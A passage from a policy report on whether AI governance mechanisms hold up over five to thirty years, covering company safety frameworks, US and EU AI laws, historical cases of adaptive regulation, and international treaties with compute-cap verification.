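This gives a survival rate of 72% after five years and 14% after thirty. If their fates were independent, the chance that at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, would still exist in 2056 is about 1 − 0.86³ = 36%. A crash in AI investment could put several out of business at once, which would lower that figure. Alphabet's size and range of businesses probably give it better odds than the average firm, but it might survive without still being a leader in AI.

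Some of the signers have already changed. Musk signed the Accord for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and the December deadlines name SpaceX instead. The new owner kept the commitment, but a buyer in a bankruptcy sale could acquire a company's models without adopting its voluntary policies, and a foreign buyer might also be out of reach of American law.

When one AI company replaces another, state and European laws hold up better than any company promise can. California's SB 53 applies to whichever developers meet its definition, so a successor would have to write its own framework. That framework might be much weaker, though, since nothing requires the successor to match its predecessor's thresholds.

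### How company frameworks do on the five tests

Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds based on dangerous abilities, which should stay relevant for much longer than thresholds based on compute. But the company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold for AI research has already proved hard to define.

Companies' own safety frameworks are easier to update than any other institution in AI governance. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trustees. Frameworks that can change this quickly are unlikely to become rigid and outdated. But a company can also drop a commitment in the month when it is hardest to keep, and this danger is greater over thirty years because the company would face many such months.

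The frameworks are weakest on independence. Anthropic has done the most to improve this, by barring outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company and letting its trustees veto the choice of reviewer. But it must get a full outside review only when a report on its most capable models is heavily redacted, or when the trustees ask for one.

The frameworks' legal basis is new and weak in the United States but stronger in Europe, where the AI Act itself imposes the duties. The frameworks need almost no public money, so an unfriendly legislature can't end them by cutting funding, although it could cut the government staff who read them.

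AI companies' safety frameworks bring benefits quickly, as the precautions on Claude Opus 4 and the warning about Astra both came within three years of the first framework. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, outside inspection and a delay before companies loosen their frameworks would be more useful than further promises. Over thirty years, the most durable part may be the companies' published records of what they changed and why. Anthropic has already explained in its changelog why fixed tests, test schedules and safety margins failed in practice, and a regulator writing rules in 2040 could learn from it even if Anthropic no longer existed.

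## Can AI laws be written so that they keep up?

AI laws can keep up with the technology if legislators fix the purpose and main duties in the statute, leave numbers and methods to a regulator, and pay someone independent to gather evidence for changing them. Few laws on any subject have worked this way. Most tools for keeping a law current depend on an official deciding to use them, and officials often have good reasons not to.

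### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described why new technologies are hard to control. Early on, a society can easily change a technology, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and those with an interest in it obstruct control.

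The European Union's AI Act ran into the first problem while legislators were still writing it. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal, which predated ChatGPT, sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. General-purpose models have no single use, so legislators had to add a separate part for them. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, argue that the Act might have been largely ineffective for these models if they had taken off after it passed. The AI industry's election spending in 2026 shows how soon the second problem can follow.

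If transformative AI is five years away, legislators will have to act on roughly what they know now. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, defend acting early because the case for strong measures can weaken with time. Closing a border, for example, does much more against an epidemic before the disease has spread. If transformative AI is thirty years away, legislators would have time to learn far more, but the interests that oppose regulation would also have decades to grow.

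Collingridge's best-known remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list others, such as keeping a range of technical options open and making a technology less sensitive to error. They also complain that scholars cite the dilemma much more than they engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge was writing about technologies, but laws can also be easy or hard to correct, depending largely on their legal form.

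### How quickly each kind of law can change

An executive order is the quickest kind of rule to undo. President Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to turn the order's reporting requirement for very large training runs into a routine one, but it had not finished the regulation when Trump took office. A finished regulation would have stayed in force until the department repealed it, which would have required another round of public comment.

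Parts of the order outlived it. California and New York use its compute threshold, and the government's testing centre continues under a new name. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Agencies have had to list the AI systems they use since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added requirements for notice, opt-out, human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept human review and appeals but dropped notice and opt-out. Congress had written the listing requirement into law in 2022, which probably helped it survive. The paper also cites a review that could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements, so a rule can fail without anyone revoking it.

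The AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law, but amending it took eight. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and Parliament passed it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment entered into force six days before the old deadline. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok.

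The EU can change its law quickly when someone powerful wants the change. Companies wanted more time, and Grok had made the public angry. The compute threshold has not changed, and there has been no comparable pressure to change it.

| Legal form | Example | Time to make | Time to change or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 2023 order on AI | months | revoked within 15 months by one signature |
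| US state law | Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | about five weeks | replaced after two years |
| US agency rule | reactor licensing rule of 2026 | more than seven years | another rulemaking |
| US federal statute | override of state AI laws | none after a year of attempts | another act of Congress |
| EU regulation | AI Act | 39 months | eight months for the 2026 amendment |
| EU delegated act | change to the compute threshold | drafting, plus three to six months for objections | the same |

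### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A federal statute can override, or "preempt", state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what the Trump administration has tried in place of a statute. In December 2025 an executive order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

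The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Yet Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled and before its main duties had taken effect. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public. Colorado's governor had voiced doubts about the original when signing it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change, but a threat with an uncertain legal basis may still have been enough to cause it.

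Congress has come closer to acting but has passed nothing. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such a time limit may not hold. Congress banned state taxes on internet access for three years in 1998, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

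In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader one (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, and would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks could bring a federal standard. Trump could still veto such a standard.

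Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, now wants it to set a floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force and override weaker ones. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, for example, New York's 72-hour rule would survive under a federal floor but not under a ceiling.

Over thirty years a federal floor is much safer than a ceiling, because states could add protections if Congress neglected the law. Congress never corrected its 1986 rule on stored e-mail, but in 2015 California required its own police to get a warrant however old the message was, which it could not have done if the 1986 law had been a ceiling. The drawback of a floor is that companies would have to follow several sets of rules. If transformative AI is five years away, a strong federal ceiling passed in 2027 might be better than years of lawsuits over state laws, though a weak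 one would be worse than the laws it replaced.

### Tools for updating, and how they fail

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to make legislators decide whether the law is still worth having, but they often renew it out of habit, as with the ban on internet taxes, or let it lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking, expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. It had wide support, but Congress took six weeks to revive it, and then only temporarily. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the June draft of that bill would extend the act to 2035.

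A sunset date also gives leverage to anyone who can block the renewal. Texas reviews most of its state agencies about every twelve years and closes those that the legislature doesn't renew. Its sunset commission has its own staff and has led to the closure of dozens of agencies, so the method can work. But in 2017 the bill to renew the board that licenses doctors stalled in a dispute over unrelated laws, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board. An AI regulator with a sunset date would face the same risk at every renewal, with a well-funded industry opposing it.

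By contrast, the Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act renew automatically. On the dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most would come up for renewal six times by 2056. Automatic renewal prevents an accidental lapse, but the Commission could keep a power it hasn't used for thirty years. The Commission must report on its use of the powers nine months before each period ends, which gives Parliament a chance to complain.

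Delegated powers usually come without a test for when to use them. Kolt and colleagues compared four AI governance frameworks, including the Biden order and the AI Act, and found that none specifies what kind of information should lead to a change. For example, the AI Act leaves unclear what evidence would make the Commission add a use to the high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't necessarily see this as a defect, because rules that try to anticipate everything tend to fail. But without a test, nobody can show that the Commission has neglected its duty. Reuel and Undheim suggested specifying criteria for reopening the definition of systemic risk. That is a good idea, although they were wrong that the Act has no provision for updating its threshold.

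Legislators can state a goal in law and leave the engineering to specialists who write technical standards. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, and leaves European standards bodies to work out how. The Commission requested these standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. Both the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the duties were late, and the 2026 amendment gives these delays as reasons for postponing the duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have the standards before the duties began. Because legislators had given this work to outside bodies, those bodies' delays helped delay the law.

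Standards can also become outdated once they are written into law. When a US agency adopts a private standard as law, it adopts one dated edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency adopts them too. OSHA, for example, took its chemical limits from an association's 1968 list, which the association has revised every year since.

A law could instead state the conditions under which it stops applying. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how aviation does this for the tools engineers use to check aircraft software. If a tool changes, its approval no longer covers it until engineers have assessed the effect and renewed the parts the change affected. If only the tool's operating environment changes, the company has to show that the new one is equivalent. Zietsman is promoting a framework based on this idea, but the aviation rule is well established.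 The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets manufacturers of medical AI set out planned changes in advance, and asks for a new application when they go beyond those changes.

An AI law could, for instance, set a compute threshold that expires once the national testing body finds a dangerous ability in a model trained with a tenth as much compute. The finding would have to be formal, or companies and judges would not know whether the threshold still applied. Those who preferred the old threshold would then put pressure on the testing body.

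### Five programmes out of 32

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American regulation that was designed to adapt. To qualify, an initiative needed an advance commitment to reconsider a rule from scratch and a systematic effort to collect new evidence for that reconsideration. Of the 32 reported initiatives they gathered, mostly in environment, health and safety, five qualified.

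More than half failed an earlier check of whether the initiative had happened at all and had led to substantive changes in rules. Six were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had kept any of them. In another case, the public nominated 71 rules for reconsideration, but the White House budget office had apparently dropped the effort by 2004. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered evidence but didn't change any rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

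The strongest of the five programmes sets limits for common air pollutants. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review each limit every five years, and outside scientists check the evidence before officials decide on a number. For fine particles, Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. The agency first limited all airborne particles. In 1987 it switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and in 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5, because studies had linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. By contrast, the export controls on computers kept the same measure for eleven years after experts had rejected it. The agency has often been late with its reviews, and it began several only after lawsuits and court orders.

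The other four were aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and two sets of nutrition standards. In aviation, an independent board investigates every civil accident and recommends changes. Regulators have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations for aviation and other kinds of transport. Reviews of the nutrition standards went from regular to occasional when agencies stopped paying for them routinely.

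All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide on the rule. In the clearest cases, outsiders such as Congress imposed the arrangement. McCray and colleagues add that treating a rule as final discourages research, since few funders will pay to study a question that officials consider closed. Scheduling a review can therefore prompt research that supplies some of the evidence the review needs.

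Their survey was small and informal, and they say further searching might find more cases. Its result fits with *Dynamic Rulemaking*, which found that agencies revise their rules quite often, because revising a rule takes much less effort than planning in advance to learn whether it works.

### Recombinant DNA: rules that loosened

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, set up an advisory committee. After an international meeting at Asilomar in California, the NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 that sorted experiments into four levels of laboratory containment and banned a few.

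The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so the agency could revise them without a new statute. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Specialists in infectious disease soon concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* could not realistically cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began loosening the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

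The committee then turned to human gene therapy and reviewed proposed trials in public. After a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial in 1999, the NIH found that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. This exposed a weakness, because the committee could adapt its guidelines only to problems it knew about. In 2019 the NIH ended its separate review of gene therapy trials, which the Food and Drug Administration already regulated, and replaced the committee with one that advises on emerging biotechnology. The old committee aged well, since it lasted 45 years and closed because another body was doing the work.

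The case is weaker evidence for AI than it looks. The findings were reassuring, and the scientists bound by the rules sat on the committee and wanted the rules loosened. Nobody had to tighten a rule against the wishes of a rich industry. The air pollution programme is a better guide to that situation, since it needed a statute and the threat of lawsuits to tighten limits over industry's objections.

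### Nuclear reactors: rules written for one machine

All of America's operating nuclear power plants are cooled by ordinary water, and the safety rules assume it. The general design criteria of 1971 are for water-cooled plants. Under a rule on emergency cooling, the metal tubes that hold the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Some newer designs dissolve the fuel in molten salt and have no such tubes.

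This did little harm for decades, because hardly anyone wanted to build another type of reactor. By the 2010s several companies did. In January 2019 a new law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write licensing rules for any kind of reactor by the end of 2027. The commission's staff produced a draft of about 1,200 pages in early 2023. Companies complained that it was harder to follow than the old rules, and a year later the commissioners told staff to drop one of the draft's two parallel sets of requirements. The commission published a proposal in October 2024 and the final rule in 2026, more than seven years after the law passed but ahead of the deadline.

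The commission could still approve new designs under the old rules by granting exemptions, and in December 2023 it approved construction of a test reactor cooled by molten salt. But each exemption takes work, and a company can't know beforehand which ones it will get.

AI rules that count training compute, or assume that a model is finished before its release, could also become outdated if progress stalled and resumed in the 2040s with a different kind of system. If transformative AI is thirty years away, taking seven years to update the rules would be tolerable, provided officials started as soon as the new systems appeared. If it is five years away, an agency that began in 2027 and took as long would not finish until 2034.

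### Predictability

Companies and courts need rules to stay the same for a while. McCray and colleagues report that officials worry about whether it is fair to enforce a rule they may soon soften, and about looking weak if they keep changing their minds. They also speculate that companies would rather have a bad rule than a changing one. The EU's postponement disadvantaged companies that had prepared for August 2026, because they had spent money that their slower rivals could put off spending.

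Suppose complying with a new rule takes a company 18 months, and legislators rewrite it every T years in ways that make the company start again. The share of the time in which the company actually complies is

(T − 1.5) / T.

That gives 25% if T is two years, 70% if it is five and 85% if it is ten. But a compute threshold left unchanged for five years could be off by a factor of more than 200, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

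These figures concern different parts of a law. A company needs a long time to build a testing team, secure its models or set up a reporting system, but once it has them it can apply a new number within weeks. Legislators could therefore keep the duties stable and let a regulator change the numbers often, on fixed dates and with notice. America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, reconsiders interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year, and businesses cope because they know when the decision will come and who will make it.

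Courts also have an older way of keeping law current, the general duty to take reasonable care, which requires different things as technology changes. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, which would have brought them weather warnings, although few tug companies used radios then. The court didn't need a law about radios to reach that ruling. The FRONTIER Act would leave such general law in place. But courts rule only after the harm, and a company learns what was reasonable when it loses. Waiting for harm is tolerable when the loss is a barge but not when it is a catastrophe, so general liability can support specific AI laws but can't replace them.

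### AI laws on the five tests

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what people use AI for. That trigger should age well, because people will probably still apply for jobs and loans in 2056. The 2026 amendment also added "other emerging AI technologies" to the list of categories that testing organisations can be qualified to assess. But a high-risk system already on sale when the duties take effect is exempt from most of them until its design changes significantly, so its maker has a reason to keep the old design.

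The EU has more power to update its AI rules than the United States, though the Commission has used little of it. American states can amend their laws in a single session, which lets them fix mistakes quickly but also leaves the laws vulnerable to industry pressure. McCray's five programmes separate the people who weigh the evidence from those who decide, but none of these laws clearly does. The AI Act's scientific panel could become a separate body for weighing evidence if the Commission had to respond to its findings.

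A statute is the most secure legal basis available, but a single act of Congress could override American state laws. The EU's AI Act is safer from repeal, but the postponement shows that its duties can still be delayed.

AI laws also differ in how soon they take effect. The AI Act's high-risk duties will begin more than six years after the Commission proposed them, and public authorities' existing systems have until August 2030 to comply, barely a year before the end of the five-year case. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, because it relied on developers' own frameworks and did not wait for outside standards. Legislators who take both cases seriously could begin with similarly simple duties and schedule independent reviews of them from the start. The record on air pollution suggests also setting a deadline for the regulator to answer each review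 and letting anyone affected sue if it misses the date.

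## Would AI treaties and international bodies hold up over decades?

A legislature can amend its own laws by vote, but changing a treaty usually takes the consent of every government that joined it. Most treaties that stayed useful for decades had a way to make changes without unanimous consent. None of the international AI arrangements in place in late 2026 has one, and most are not binding. Some will probably still exist in 2056, since about 70% of international organisations last thirty years, but with their present powers they would be little more than places to talk.

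### What exists in late 2026

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature a convention on AI, which it calls the first binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). Parties must assess the risks of AI that public authorities use and give people a way to complain if that AI violates their rights. They can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Defence falls outside the convention, and parties may exempt national security.

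The convention is not yet in force. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. If all four came this month, the convention would take effect in April 2027. The EU will apply it to companies through the AI Act, so it adds little in Europe for now. It would matter more if a later European majority wanted to drastically weaken the Act, because the convention would still set a minimum.

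The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the Panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were falling behind AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). It was the first international discussion of AI for 111 of the countries there. Neither body can require governments or companies to do anything.

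National evaluation bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members. The network and its American and British members have since dropped "safety" from their names. The members run joint tests and compare methods.

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By 23 November, Macron put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders.

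The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On serious incidents, the signatories commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

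In September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). It would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that could not otherwise implement the measures (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

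The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are holding their own separate talks. In September they agreed to talk regularly about AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the US Treasury secretary as saying in November that the talks had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

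| Arrangement | Parties | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to a conference of the parties, once in force |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Open to all UN members | None | None |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members | None, but members share testing methods | None |
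| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Voluntary promises on disclosure, outside evaluation and shutdown | None |
| US–China dialogue | Two | Hold talks and keep an incident channel | None |

### A draft treaty to cap training compute

In 2025, Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement far stricter than any of these. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a registered facility open to monitoring. The agreement would also ban research that makes training much more efficient or cheating easier to hide. People could still use existing models.

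The two limits fit together. At about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, sixteen H100s would reach the cap in

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. Someone with a hidden cluster just small enough to escape registration could not break the cap quickly, though several such clusters working together might. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, so the agreement would stop frontier training at once. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and that better training methods could weaken the agreement.

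### What kept older regimes useful

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, works with fixed amounts. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Critics say skilled designers need much less, but no discovery will reduce the amount to a gram. Plutonium-239 also loses less than 0.1% of its atoms in thirty years, so inspectors will be measuring essentially the same material for decades.

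For decades, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors mostly checked only what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site the IAEA inspected regularly. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples that can reveal traces of enrichment. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran has not done so. Even with a fixed quantity to count, the IAEA needed the right to inspect undeclared sites.

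The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. That wording covers organisms nobody had imagined in 1972, so the ban is still relevant half a century later. But the convention has no inspectors to check whether members comply. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining, and Russia admitted this only in 1992. Governments negotiated over an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

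The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, handles change better than most treaties. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties can tighten the limits on any chemical already on the list by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limit binds every party after six months, without further ratification. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that each country has to ratify. Under similar rules, parties to an AI treaty could quickly lower a compute cap, but replacing compute with a better measure would require the slower amendment process. A similar change of measure in American export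 controls stalled for eleven years.

Amendments to the technical rules of the main safety convention of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Under an earlier version, two thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. The newer procedure stops indifferent countries from holding up changes, but determined opponents still can. In October 2025, after the United States threatened penalties against countries that supported a carbon price on shipping, IMO members postponed the vote on it for a year.

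CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from 1949 to 1994 without a treaty. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept lists of technologies, including computers, that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno identify three problems with the arrangement. The lists grew, which made them harder to enforce and tempted members to cheat. The Soviet Union still got key technologies through smuggling, spying and third countries. The controls also caused repeated quarrels among the allies, especially when the United States tried to impose its own rules on them.

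The worst quarrel came in 1987, when American analysts noticed that Soviet submarine propellers had become much quieter. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machines used to make them. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, report that the Norwegian ministry had listed the machines as spare parts for a civilian facility. The United States responded by banning Toshiba's products.

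Galeev and Sastry nevertheless think that CoCom worked. Lind and Mastanduno are less sure, because the Soviet economy was so bad at using the technology it obtained. A truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be competing for the same IBM computer. In 1978 the official who had run the Defense Department's export controls estimated that they had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. That official had a stake in the answer. Even if the estimate is right, a similar delay would cover much of the wait if transformative AI is five years away, but only a small part of it if transformative AI is thirty years away. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to weaken over time, partly because Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at using the technology they obtain.

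CoCom's members shared an enemy. Once that enemy was gone, their work continued in a much weaker form under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 participants, including Russia, and doesn't oblige them to restrict the items on its lists. An AI regime between the United States and China would lack a shared enemy from the start.

### Counting operations is harder than counting plutonium

A compute cap is harder to verify than nuclear safeguards because it limits an activity, while safeguards track a material. Plutonium exists before and after its use in a reactor, so inspectors can weigh it, seal it and check it again a year later. A training run ends and leaves a file that anyone can copy. Enriching uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth swipe, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has been answering customers' questions.

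The amount of computing power that matters also shrinks each year as training methods improve, so a cap that is safe when governments sign it would become too loose unless they kept lowering it. Modern centrifuge plants are smaller and easier to hide than older enrichment plants, but the weight of nuclear material in a bomb has stayed within the same rough range since 1945. The draft's ban on efficiency research would slow the fall in the computing power needed, but no major treaty has been good at policing what people think about and write.

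A treaty could count chips instead, since they are physical objects with serial numbers, but faster chips would soon strain that approach as well. If the fastest chips double in speed every three years, a single one will match the registration limit of sixteen H100s by about 2035. The limit would then cover individual chips, and later perhaps ordinary office computers, as American export rules nearly did in the 1990s. Governments could raise the limit, but then clusters too small to register could train more capable models than before.

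### What hardware could verify

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed methods of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits by how close they are to working. The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include counters on the chip that record how much computing it has done, cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model as declared, and locks that stop the chip at a limit.

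The methods that already work are coarser. Cloud companies' billing records show who used which chips and for how long, but they leave out data centres that a government or company runs for itself. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. If inspectors monitored 10,000 large computing jobs, of which 500 were AI training, and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 475 training runs and 475 other jobs, such as climate simulations. Inspectors would have to look at all 950.

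Electricity use can reveal a very large data centre, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat, but smaller training runs are harder to detect. Ansari mentions that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket uses. BLOOM took roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run close to the proposed cap could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial building, and newer chips would need even less power.

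Chips could supply much better evidence if their makers designed them to. The H100 already counts its own operations, but these counters are meant for debugging and software can access them. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The time needed is a bigger problem than the space. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, plus four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035, too late for the five-year case but in good time for the thirty-year one.

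Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break, because a treaty needs only evidence of tampering. IAEA seals work this way. In December 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. The whole world knew within days, but no government was willing to do what it would have taken to stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later. A country that broke the seals on a large AI data centre might need only months to train a dangerous model, so the other parties would have to agree on a response beforehand.

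Even excellent chips could show only how much computing had taken place and perhaps which model it had trained, not how dangerous that model was. They could not account for computing done on older chips without counters. Ansari also warns that the opportunity to require such chips is closing. Governments could now require a new design by persuading a handful of chipmakers, but that may no longer be true by the time the design is ready.

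### Starting small or starting strict

Supporters of a modest convention can point to the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research and keep meeting, without limiting any chemical. Two years later they agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol. Governments that would refuse a strict treaty will join a mild one, their officials get to know one another, and the rules can tighten as the evidence comes in. This approach suits a technology whose dangers are still unclear, and it suits the smaller countries that make up most of the UN, which want access to AI as well as protection from it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and treaty drafters could offer that early.

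But many conventions that start out modest stay that way. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after half a century. Governments agreed on a framework convention on climate change in 1992, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The ozone treaties had the advantages that companies could make substitutes for CFCs at a tolerable cost and that the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Macron has proposed something similar for AI, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets.

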